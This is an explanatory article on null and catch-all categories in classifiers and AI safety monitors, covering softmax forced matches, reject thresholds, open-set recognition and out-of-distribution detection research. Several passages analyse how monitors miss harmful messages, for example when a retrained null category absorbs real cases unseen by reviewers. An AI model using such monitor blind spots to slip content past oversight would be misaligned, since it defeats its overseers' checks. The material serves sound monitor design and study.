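# Null and catch-all categories in classifiers, detectors and safety monitors

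## What null and catch-all categories are, and why a classifier without one must match something

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category from a fixed list. For example, a digit reader sorts images into the numerals 0 to 9, and a content filter sorts messages by the kind of harm they might do. In use, many inputs fit none of the listed categories, so designers often add an output for them. A null category means "none of the listed categories applies", and it normally raises no alarm. A catch-all category, such as "other unsafe content", means "this is the kind of thing we are looking for, but it fits no specific entry", and it still raises an alarm.

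Safety monitors, which screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems for harmful material, use both null and catch-all categories. A system with neither has to match every input to one of its specific categories.

### Why some category always wins

Take a message monitor with three categories: fraud, threat and malware. A user pastes in a recipe for lentil soup. The monitor's neural network computes a raw score for each category, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

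$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of category *c*, and the sum runs over every category on the list. In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, an early paper on digit reading, Denker and leCun explain that such a step is used because numbers that represent the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must be positive and sum to one. Suppose the recipe gets the scores below. The last column is for a version of the monitor with a fourth output.

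| Category | Score | *e* to the score | Probability with three outputs | Probability with four outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2.0 | 7.39 | 78.6% | 11.5% |
| Threat | 0.5 | 1.65 | 17.5% | 2.6% |
| Malware | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| None of these | 4.0 | 54.60 | (absent) | 85.3% |

With three outputs, the monitor labels the soup as fraud with a probability of 79 percent. This is a forced match, in which a classifier assigns a listed category to an input that fits none. The three probabilities must sum to one, so at least one of them must be a third or more. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) write in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that softmax "by construction cannot return none of the known classes".

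The 79 percent is fraud's share among the three candidates, all of which may fit the input badly. Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores, so the result is the same whether the scores are all high or all low. If we subtract 10 from every score, fraud gets −8, threat −9.5 and malware −11. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, the factor cancels, and fraud still comes out at 79 percent.

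The exponential also magnifies the gaps between scores. A category that scores 1 point higher than each of the other two gets a probability of 58 percent, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 96 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to classify handwritten digits. On average, the network assigned a probability of 91 percent to its top-ranked digit.

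Some classifiers give confident answers to inputs that are unlike any of their categories. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult discuss a classifier that picks the category whose average example is nearest to the input, and they warn that under softmax a point far from all the averages gets a probability near 1. Suppose two categories have averages at 0 and 1 on a line, and each category's score is minus half the squared distance from the input to its average. An input at 2 gets 82 percent for the nearer category, while an input at 20, which resembles neither, gets more than 99.9999 percent.

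Suppose the classifier has a fourth output, "none of these". If the recipe scores 4.0 on it, the null category gets 85 percent and fraud drops to 12. If the recipe scores only 1.0, fraud still ranks first, with 61 percent to the null category's 22. A null category therefore works only if somebody arranges for uninteresting inputs to score high on it.

The simplest way to add a null category is to add a fixed term to the denominator of the softmax. Dhamija and colleagues trace this method to Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), whose paper *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures* used it. The term acts as an extra output whose score training never changes, and Matan's group read it as "none of the above". Because that score is fixed, the level of the other scores affects the result again. With the null score at 0, the original recipe scores still give fraud 71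 percent, but the lowered scores, with fraud at −8, now give the null output 99.96 percent.

### Ways to decline

Designers have at least six ways to let a system decline or hedge.

| Design | How it works | Example | Does an alarm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background class | An extra output learns from examples of uninteresting input | A street-camera detector labels a patch of hedge "background" | No |
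| Threshold on the score | A rule withholds every label if the top score is too low | A digit reader returns no digit for a smudge that scores 41% against a cutoff of 80% | Only if withheld cases go to somebody |
| "None of the above" for a language model | The prompt lists one more answer | Offered fraud, threat, malware or none of the above, the model picks the last for a soup recipe | No |
| Separate yes/no outputs | Each category gets its own independent probability | A recipe scores below 50% on all three questions, so the result is 0, 0, 0 | No |
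| Catch-all category | An extra label covers harmful input outside the list | A guide to poisoning a reservoir goes to "other harmful" | Yes |
| "Uncertain" | An extra label sends the case to a person or a stronger model | A novelist's question about forging passports goes to a reviewer | The reviewer decides |

A background class replaces Matan's constant null score with a learned one. Engineers collect uninteresting examples and train the network to score them high on the extra output. Dhamija and colleagues distinguish between known negatives, which are uninteresting kinds of input that engineers include in the training data, and unseen unknowns, which are all the other inputs the background class has to handle and appear only in use. Engineers who train a background class assume that the known negatives represent the unseen unknowns. Dhamija and colleagues doubt that this holds outside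 academic datasets, because there is a near-infinite variety of things to reject.

A threshold needs no such examples, and engineers can add it to a finished classifier. *SmoothOperator* (2026) gives the current form of the rule, in which the classifier names the most likely known category if the input's score is at least θ and otherwise answers "unknown". This is one form of reject option. According to decision theory, θ should be set so that the classifier withholds the label when the expected loss of its best guess exceeds that of withholding. In practice the results are sensitive to θ, and raising it from 75 to 80 percent is enough to stop the monitor from reporting the soup as fraud.

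The score itself may also be a poor guide. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) still describes softmax probabilities as an unreliable way to spot unknown categories. Hendrycks and Gimpel are more hopeful, because although their noise images got very high probabilities, a randomly chosen real digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90 percent of the time. A threshold needs only this ranking, so the scores can be useful even when the percentages are misleading.

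*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes another problem with thresholds. A classifier can withhold a label because two listed categories fit about equally well or because none fits, but many reject options target the first case and catch the second only by chance. A scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 5 splits the probability and falls below the cutoff, but a letter Q may look enough like a 0, and unlike every other digit, to score above it.

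Separate yes/no outputs avoid the competition between categories. The usual formula for each is $e^{z}/(e^{z}+1)$, which is softmax between that category and a fixed alternative with score 0. Each category therefore has its own null option, and the results need not sum to one. For the lowered scores, all three results are below a tenth of a percent, and "all zeros" serves as the null answer. For the original scores, fraud gets 88 percent and threat 62, so at a cutoff of 50 percent the soup example would now be flagged as both. This design allows the classifier to flag nothing, but it still has to be trained to give low scores to inputs that fit no category.

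A null category is easiest to add when the classifier is a language model, because it takes one more line in the prompt, "none of the above", and no retraining.

### Silence and alarm

A null category and a catch-all can look alike in a written taxonomy, since both tend to come last in the list. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) lists nine harm categories for LLaVA Guard, a safety classifier for images, and a tenth category marked "NA". NA is a null category, so an image assigned to it is allowed through.

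*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of harm categories drawn up at Nvidia for training safety classifiers. It has 12 core categories plus "Other", which human annotators chose when content looked unsafe but no core category applied. They then picked from a list of further hazards or described the hazard in their own words. The team later sorted those descriptions into nine finer categories, including malware and fraud. "Other" let annotators record that the content was unsafe, and it also gave the designers material for extending the list. With only the 12 categories and "Safe", annotators would have had to put each of those cases in a category that didn't fit or label it safe.

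*Aegis2.0* also has a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous content. An operator can set up a defensive system that blocks content with this label or a permissive one that lets it pass, so the label can act as an alarm in one product and as a null category in another. A category's role depends on what happens to an input after it gets the label, and the category's name can mislead. For example, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), a paper on object detection, calls the detector's background output a "catch-all" class, although inputs assigned to it produce no detection.

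### Where the designs came from

Most of these ideas are older than the systems that now depend on them. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes a reader for digits from US mail that rejected a small percentage of them as unclassifiable. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 1 percent error rate on zip codes with about 9 percent of the digits rejected. Matan's "none of the above" output followed in 1990, and Bromley and Denker called the garbage class "rubbish" in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993). In *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, Garris and Wilson of the US standards institute NIST compared a simple threshold with a second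 network that learned when to accept the first one's answers. Object detectors then made the extra class routine. Girshick's detector scores around 2,000 candidate regions per image, so it needs a class for regions that contain nothing of interest. In the 2010s the general problem became known as open-set recognition, which means classifying inputs from known categories and rejecting those from categories absent from training. Mahdavi and Carvalho credit Walter Scheirer and colleagues with the first formal statement of the problem, which penalizes a classifier for extending its known categories far from the training examples. Bendale and Boult quote the same group's demand that calling something unknown "should always be a valid outcome".

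### Counting the errors

For the message monitor, a false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless message that gets a listed category. A false negative is a message that should raise an alarm but doesn't, either because it scored below a threshold or because it was put in the null category. A false rejection is an input that belongs to a listed category but goes to the null category or gets no label. If nobody looks at it again, a false rejection is also a false negative. If it goes to a reviewer who classifies it correctly, it only takes up the reviewer's time. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, count one more error, misidentification, where the system confuses two known categories. This error is fairly mild in a monitor, because the message still raises an alarm, though with the wrong category.

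A classifier can wrongly reject an input with high confidence. Erlygin and colleagues describe how a corrupted image of a known subject can produce features far from every stored example, so the model gives "unknown" a probability near 1. A reviewer who checks only low-confidence rejections will miss this error.

The null rate is the share of inputs that a system assigns to its null category. It means little on its own, since a system that assigns every input to that category has a null rate of 100 percent and no false alarms. Readers also need the base rate, which is how common the target is among all inputs, to interpret it.

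Suppose the monitor handles 10,000 messages, 10 of which are bad. Without a null category, it would raise 10,000 alarms. With a decent null category, suppose it catches 9 of the 10 bad messages and has a false positive rate of 1 percent, so it wrongly flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless messages. Only about one alarm in twelve is then real. Catching the tenth bad message would only raise that to one in eleven, because harmless messages are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

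Overall accuracy can mislead when one class far outnumbers the other, as Hendrycks and Gimpel warn. A monitor that put all 10,000 messages in the null category would be right 99.9 percent of the time but miss all 10 messages it should have caught.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by strengthening the null category. Suppose they retrain it and it now absorbs 90 of the 100 false alarms, along with one of the 9 true ones. Reviewers then get 18 alarms instead of 109, and 8 of the 18 are real. Judged only by its alarms, the monitor looks much better. But the null category now holds 9,982 messages, 2 of which are bad, and someone who reads 500 of them at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one bad message.

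If the retraining had not lost a true alarm, the reviewers would have received 19 alarms instead of 18. Nobody can tell from the queue that one is missing. So when a team adds a null category and false alarms fall, the errors may be gone, or the system may now be putting real cases in the null category, where nobody reviews them.

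## What decision theory and learning theory predict

Whether to accept more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms depends on how harmful each error is. Decision theory uses the relative harm to set a rule for when to withhold a label. That rule requires accurate probabilities, and learning theory has mostly negative results on how to get them for inputs that nobody collected.

### When withholding a label pays

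C. K. Chow developed the standard rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and withholding the label costs *c*, which is less than 1. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the probability that category *y* is correct for input *x*, known as the posterior probability. A classifier that names its best category has an expected cost of $1 - \max_y \eta_y(x)$, the chance that the label is wrong. If it withholds the label, it pays *c* for certain. Chow's rule takes the cheaper action, so the classifier rejects when

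$$\max_y \eta_y(x) \le 1 - c$$

The total cost is the sum over all inputs, so taking the cheaper action on each one also gives the lowest total.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give the rule for two categories in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. Let *c* be the penalty for withholding a label, where a wrong label has a penalty of 1. With *c* at 0.2, the classifier labels an input "harmful" if the probability of harm is above 80 percent, labels it "harmless" if the probability is below 20 percent, and otherwise withholds the label. The rule doesn't require exact probabilities, since 88 percent and 96 percent lead to the same decision. If *c* is 0.5 or more, there is no reason to withhold a label, because the more probable label is right at least half the time.

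For a monitor, passing a harmful message and blocking a harmless one are rarely equally bad. Suppose the monitor can pass a message, flag it (which blocks it) or refer it to a reviewer who always decides correctly. Let *p* be the probability that the message is harmful, *M* the loss from passing a harmful message, *F* the loss from blocking a harmless one and *R* the loss from a review. The expected losses are then $pM$ for passing, $(1-p)F$ for flagging and $R$ for referring. Passing is better than referring when *p* is below $R/M$, and flagging is better than referring when *p* is above $1 - R/F$.

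| Cost of a miss (*M*) | Cost of a false alarm (*F*) | Cost of a review (*R*) | Pass below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 50 | 20 | 1 | 2% | 95% |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 4% | 60% |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The first row is Chow's rule with *c* at 0.2. Making the penalty for a miss ten times as large moves the lower boundary from 20 percent to 2 percent but doesn't change the upper one, because blocking a message never causes a miss. A larger penalty for false alarms moves only the upper boundary. A larger penalty for reviews narrows the middle band from both sides. In the last row the band disappears, so the monitor passes or flags every message, with a single boundary at $F/(M+F)$. Reviewers' mistakes add to the effective penalty for a referral, which also narrows the band.

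These predictions assume that the estimated probabilities are accurate. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, when they are not, Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each category does better.

Chow's rule also assumes that the list of categories is complete. It suits what Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues call ambiguity rejection in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), where several categories could fit the input. For novelty rejection, where the input is unlike the training data, the rule can do the opposite of the best policy. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs examples of this. In one, the known categories are all equally likely for every input, so the rule rejects every input, although the best policy is to accept them all. In another, it accepts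 every input when the best policy is to reject them all.

The same paper sets separate costs for rejecting a familiar input ($c_{in}$) and for accepting an unfamiliar one ($c_{out}$), and gives mislabeling a familiar input the remaining cost, $1 - c_{in} - c_{out}$. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, the best policy is to reject when

$$(1 - c_{in} - c_{out})\,(1 - \max_y \eta_y(x)) + c_{out}\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} > c_{in}$$

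Here $\eta$ covers only the known categories. The first term is the ordinary risk of confusing two of them. The second contains a density ratio, which is the input's probability density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. If $c_{in}$ is 0.2, $c_{out}$ is 0.4, and the classifier is 95 percent sure which known category fits best, the first term is only 0.02, but the system should still reject the input if the density ratio is above 0.45. Confidence among the known categories doesn't determine that ratio, so the designer has to get it from another source.

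### What a background class learns

A background class is a way to estimate the density ratio. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, work out what an ideal network learns when engineers put all their negatives into one extra category. Written as odds, the result is

$$\frac{P(\text{listed} \mid x)}{P(\text{null} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{listed})}{p(x \mid \text{negatives})} \times \frac{\text{share of listed examples in training}}{\text{share of negatives in training}}$$

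The probability of harm that a monitor assigns to a message can depend heavily on the negatives in its training data. Suppose a monitor looks only for the phrase "wire transfer", which appears in 30 percent of the harmful training messages and 1 percent of the negatives, and the two groups are the same size. The odds are 30 to 1, so the monitor gives any message with the phrase a 97 percent probability of harm. If the engineers had included more business mail, so that the phrase appeared in 10 percent of the negatives, the odds would be 3 to 1 and the same message would get a probability of 75 percent, even with the same harmful examples.

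The ratio is informative only for kinds of input the engineers sampled. If the fraud examples cover some kind of message and the negatives don't, the ideal network assigns a probability of 1 to harm. This can happen with a hard negative missing from the negatives, meaning a harmless input that closely resembles a listed category, such as a ransom note in a crime novel. If a new kind of fraud reads like the negatives, the network assigns high probability to the null category. Where neither collection has examples, the ratio is zero over zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that the probability is undefined there and recommend negatives that cover the whole space of possible inputs. A real network still outputs a number for such an input, which depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

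The other factor in the formula, the mix of training examples, is easier to fix. Engineers often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, although harmful ones are rare in use. If only the shares differ, they can correct the null score by adding a constant:

$$z_{\text{null}}^{\text{new}} = z_{\text{null}} + \ln\left(\frac{\text{odds of a null input in use}}{\text{odds of a null input in training}}\right)$$

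Suppose 10 messages in 10,000 are harmful in use. The odds of a null input are then 999 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in training, so the constant is ln 999, or about 6.9. If the uncorrected monitor gives a message a 95 percent probability of being harmful, the odds of harm are 19 to 1. Dividing those odds by 999 lowers the probability to 1.9 percent. With the costs in the second row of the table above, the boundary is 2 percent, so the uncorrected monitor would block the message and the corrected one would pass it.

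The correction calibrates the probabilities, but it doesn't help the monitor tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Researchers measure that ability with the AUROC, which in this field is the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of distributions exactly when they rank all inputs in the same order. Such scores also have the same false positive rate at any given catch rate. Adding a constant to the null score doesn't change the order of the null probabilities, and neither does moving the threshold on them. Either step can reduce false alarms, but only by increasing misses.

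### Different methods, the same ingredients

Several alternatives to the background class also train on outliers. One is a separate yes/no classifier that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Energy-based detection trains the network so that the sum of its exponentiated scores is high on familiar inputs and low on outliers. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known categories when it gets an outlier, without adding an output.

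Bitterwolf and colleagues show that with ideal training, the yes/no classifier, the energy method and the background class's probability all rank inputs in the same order, by the chance that each input is familiar. Outlier exposure combines that chance with the classifier's confidence in its top category. For example, a classifier with three harm categories might receive two messages. The first is 90 percent likely to belong to one of the categories, but fraud and threat fit it equally well. The second is only 60 percent likely to belong, but is certainly fraud if it does. A background class ranks the first message as more familiar, at 90 percent against 60. Outlier exposure reverses the order, scoring the first at 48 percent and the second at 73.

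These equivalences hold for ideal networks with unlimited data, and real training can fall well short of that. Still, the methods all performed similarly when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them in the same way on small photographs. A designer probably gains more from choosing better negatives than from choosing among these methods.

A detector can be built without negatives by modeling only how common each input is among the familiar data. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this ranks inputs in the same order as a classifier trained to separate familiar data from uniform noise. If the familiar data are photographs of cats, such a classifier may learn little about what distinguishes cats from foxes, because it only has to tell the photographs from something like television static.

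### Claiming too much territory

Scheirer and colleagues put the problem of unfamiliar inputs in geometric terms in 2013. Their open-space risk, as Mahdavi and Carvalho describe it, comes to

$$\text{open-space risk of category } k = \frac{\text{volume of open space labeled } k}{\text{total volume labeled } k}$$

Open space is the region far from any training example of the category. Open-space risk is the share of the category's region, as drawn by the classifier, that lies in open space. Suppose all the fraud examples lie between 0 and 1 on a line, and anything beyond 1.5 counts as open space. A classifier that labels everything from 0 to 2 as fraud has an open-space risk of 0.5 out of 2, or 25 percent. If it labels everything from 0 to 100 as fraud, the risk is 98.5 percent.

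Training error alone can't distinguish these two classifiers, since both label every fraud example correctly. Scheirer's group therefore minimized a weighted sum of open-space risk and training error. Their first method added a second boundary parallel to the usual one, so that a category occupied a slab instead of half of all space. The slab is still infinite in the other directions, which Mahdavi and Carvalho consider a flaw. They also criticize Chow's rule and similar thresholds for leaving infinite regions labeled, since these rules withhold labels near the border between categories but still label regions far from it.

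### When detection is learnable at all

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a training procedure could learn to spot unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the answer. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) inputs come from outside the training distribution. Detection is learnable if some procedure gets as close as we like to the best achievable error as its training data grow, whatever the true distributions are within an agreed set.

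Their first result is that no procedure can do this if the set includes every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because some of those pairs overlap. For example, "I know where you live" may be a threat or a line from a film. The best decision depends on how common each use is, and a training set of threats contains no information about that.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap may contain either more familiar data or something new. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a small image has so many possible versions that the result helps little in practice. The researchers do find favorable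 cases, such as unfamiliar images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case with no fixed limit. This disproved a conjecture by Fang's group. The paper also shows that detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width separates the two kinds of input. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. Detection can also be learnable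 if the probability distributions are smooth enough.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have such convenient properties. That is plausible when the task is to tell photographs of animals from photographs of textures, but it is risky to assume for a fraud monitor, because skilled phishers copy a bank's real emails as closely as they can.

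### The wrong question

The theorems about familiar-only training bear on many detectors that engineers attach to finished classifiers. Some use the classifier's confidence, and others use its features, the internal measurements from which it computes its scores. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this whole approach is misconceived. The detectors are meant to identify inputs from a different distribution, but confidence shows only whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and distance in feature space shows only whether the input produces unusual features. A classifier that separates cats from dogs may label an airplane as one or the other with high confidence, because it never needed to learn what distinguishes airplanes from pets.

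Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. A standard detector that measures the distance to the nearest category got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network could tell its three training categories apart with 95 percent accuracy without the features that separate cats from dogs.

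A network can have low confidence on familiar images and high confidence on unfamiliar ones, so confidence is an unreliable way to tell them apart. Many images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, contain several objects, so a network can reasonably assign low confidence to its labels for them even though they are familiar. Confidence-based detectors separated those images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues tested 14 models with cutoffs that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, and on average the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

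The same kind of cutoff did worse in a test on text. A language model that classified the relationship between two sentences accepted over 90 percent of the examples from each of two other datasets. But one of those datasets was built for the same task, so accepting its examples is arguably correct.

The failure comes partly from missing information and partly from using the available information badly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On hard datasets, even this "oracle" made errors that no detector using those features can avoid. But it also did much better than the ordinary detectors. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature data improved the distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average. However, the useful directions differ from one unfamiliar dataset to the next, so an engineer can't choose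 them without examples of what the detector will face.

A more accurate model of the familiar data isn't always a better detector of unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the familiar data follow a bell curve centered on 0 and the unfamiliar data follow one centered on 2. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, inputs count as more suspect the further they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's center far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very badly, but inputs then count as more suspect the further right they are, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. The best detector here depends on where the unfamiliar data are, which can't be determined from the familiar data.

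Li and colleagues call an extra "anything else" class the most natural way to resolve the mismatch, since the classifier then estimates something close to the right quantity, but they doubt that it will often work. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The density-ratio account implies this pattern. They argue that in a setting such as autonomous driving, the surprises are different each time, so the training examples can't represent them all.

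### Replies and later tests

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports part of this argument and qualifies it. One detector scored 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, well below chance, because the supposedly unfamiliar class, office memos, was also in the training data. When Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the models, the score rose to 0.911. Some reported failures may therefore be faults in the benchmark.

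The gap that Li and colleagues describe remained, though. Across 19 clean settings, a simple classifier with access to labeled unfamiliar examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without them matched it. The size of the gap varied widely. On the document sets, a plain distance measure got 0.86 to 0.94, against the labeled classifier's 0.96 to 0.99. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every detector without labeled examples scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the labeled classifier got 0.88. A detector that answers "the wrong question" can therefore still be useful when the unfamiliar inputs lie far from the familiar ones. The comparison also favors the labeled classifier, which trained on the class it had to detect.

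Training with labels doesn't always improve detection. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. The strongest family of detectors averaged 0.553, even with its best member chosen for each setting, and classifiers trained with labels scored 0.554. If the models' features contain almost no information about what makes an input unfamiliar, a null category that relies on those features won't detect unfamiliar inputs either.

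Information about what doesn't belong has helped elsewhere. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) built a test from unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's validation set. With cutoffs that kept 95 percent of familiar images, every conventional classifier accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. For models that match images with text, the researchers also tried a vocabulary of negative words, which name things outside the known categories. This method beat the best score-based detector for six of eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points, and the choice and size of the vocabulary mattered most. A 2025 review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, likewise finds that detectors trained on labeled outliers tend to do better if the training data are broad enough.

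*Trust The Typical* (2026) rejects training on outliers for language-model safety, on the grounds that it requires an "OOD oracle", someone who can anticipate the threats. It proposes modeling typical safe text instead and treating departures from it as suspect. A classifier with a background class tends to miss new kinds of attack, because it may put them in the null category when they resemble the harmless examples. A model of typical text flags unusual input, so it tends to raise false alarms about new harmless input, such as a message in a rare dialect. Both designs miss an attack that reads like ordinary text. The choice between them depends partly on the costs given to missed threats and false alarms in Chow's rule.

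### A prediction to test

Together these results suggest that a null category reduces one type of error only by increasing another, unless it adds information about what harmless input looks like. Raising the threshold or adding a constant to the null score adds no such information. A background class adds only what its negative training examples contain, so it should help most on inputs that resemble those examples and least on hard negatives that nobody collected. The model may also have the information already. A language model trained on thousands of recipes can recognize one, but it has no suitable label for it if the prompt offers only fraud, threat and malware.

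Catching fewer bad messages in exchange for fewer false alarms can still be worthwhile if false alarms do enough harm. To find out whether an improvement is only a trade of this kind, engineers have to compare monitors at the same catch rate. The retrained monitor from the earlier example cut false alarms from 100 to 10 but caught 8 bad messages instead of 9. Its engineers could raise the old monitor's cutoff for flagging messages until it also caught only 8, and count its false alarms. If there were about 10, the retraining achieved no more than a higher cutoff would have. If there were 60, adding the null category made the monitor better at telling harmless messages from bad ones.

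## Experiments with image classifiers on unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

The theory predicts that training on negatives should help a lot with new images of the same kinds and much less with unknown kinds that were absent from training. Image classifiers allow a clean test of this, because researchers control which kinds of image a network sees in training and which it sees only afterwards. Most of the experiments fit the prediction, but their results differ on the best way to use the negatives. In 2026 a research team reversed a ranking of these methods that most of its members had published two years earlier.

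### Three ways to use a negative example

During training, a network compares its probabilities for each example with a target and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. The usual measure of the difference is cross-entropy:

$$J = -\sum_c t_c \ln p_c$$

Here $t_c$ is the target for category *c* and $p_c$ is its softmax probability. For a fraud message, the target is 1 for fraud and 0 for every other category. Engineers can leave a harmless message, such as the soup recipe, out of training, give it its own output, or push the network towards equal probabilities for all the listed categories.

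| Method | Outputs | Target for a fraud message | Target for a soup recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore negatives | Fraud, threat, malware | (1, 0, 0) | None, since the recipe is not in the training data |
| Background class | Fraud, threat, malware, none | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Entropic open-set loss | Fraud, threat, malware | (1, 0, 0) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |

Dhamija and colleagues introduced the entropic open-set loss in 2018, naming it after entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. The method adds no output, so it also needs a threshold. If a recipe gets 33 percent for each of three categories, any higher threshold rejects it.

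With the soup scores from the first section (2.0 for fraud, 0.5 for threat and −1.0 for malware), the entropic loss is 1.74. Its minimum is ln 3, or about 1.10, which the network reaches when the three probabilities are equal. The push on each score is the target probability, 1/3, minus the current probability. Training pushes the fraud score down with a strength of 0.45, the threat score up with 0.16 and the malware score up with 0.29.

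The entropic loss also tends to shorten the feature vectors of negatives. A feature vector is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image, and the network computes each category's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. If they are all zero, all the scores are equal (provided the last layer adds no constants), and Dhamija and colleagues prove that a zero vector gives the lowest possible entropic loss on a negative. Ordinary networks already tend to give unfamiliar images shorter vectors. In a digit reader trained without negatives, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for unfamiliar images. With the entropic loss, the averages were 50 and 1.5. A variant called the Objectosphere loss directly penalizes long vectors for negatives and short vectors for listed categories.

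To compare methods, Dhamija and colleagues set the threshold so that a fixed share of unfamiliar images wrongly got a listed category. They then measured the correct-classification rate, the share of familiar images that got the right label and cleared the threshold. In a test of digit classifiers, the negatives were handwritten letters and the unfamiliar images were characters from Devanagari, an Indian script. With 1 percent of the Devanagari characters wrongly labeled as digits, the correct-classification rate was 8 percent without negatives, 75 percent with a background class and 96 percent with the entropic loss.

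The advantage didn't hold for a network that sorted small color photographs into ten categories. With house numbers as the unseen unknowns, the rates were 46 percent without negatives, 48 with a background class and 43 with the entropic loss. The choice of negatives also mattered. Training a digit reader with letters as negatives protected it against photographs, but training it with photographs did not protect it against letters. A network can learn to reject photographs using crude differences that don't help it tell an O from a 0.

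### The ImageNet comparison

In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) compared the three methods on ImageNet photographs, which are harder to classify than ten digits. They used three protocols that differ in how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones.

- In protocol 1, the listed categories are dog breeds, the known negatives are other four-legged animals, and the unseen unknowns are things like vehicles, devices and food.
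- In protocol 2, the listed categories and the known negatives are different breeds of hunting dog, and the unseen unknowns are other four-legged animals.
- In protocol 3, the team split each of several groups of related categories into listed categories, known negatives and unseen unknowns, so all three resemble one another.

For each protocol, the team tried all fifteen combinations of the three training methods and five ways of scoring the result. The table gives the correct-classification rate at a 1 percent false positive rate for the simplest score, the highest softmax probability. The known negatives in the test set are new photographs of kinds that appeared in training.

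| Protocol | Unfamiliar test images | Negatives ignored | Background class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known negatives | 19% | 37% | 60% |
| 1 | Unseen unknowns | 32% | 37% | 41% |
| 2 | Known negatives | 11% | 24% | 36% |
| 2 | Unseen unknowns | 19% | 15% | 23% |
| 3 | Known negatives | Unreachable | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | Unseen unknowns | Unreachable | 24% | 29% |

"Unreachable" means no cutoff could hold false positives to 1 percent, because the network gave too many unfamiliar images a probability that the computer could not distinguish from 1.

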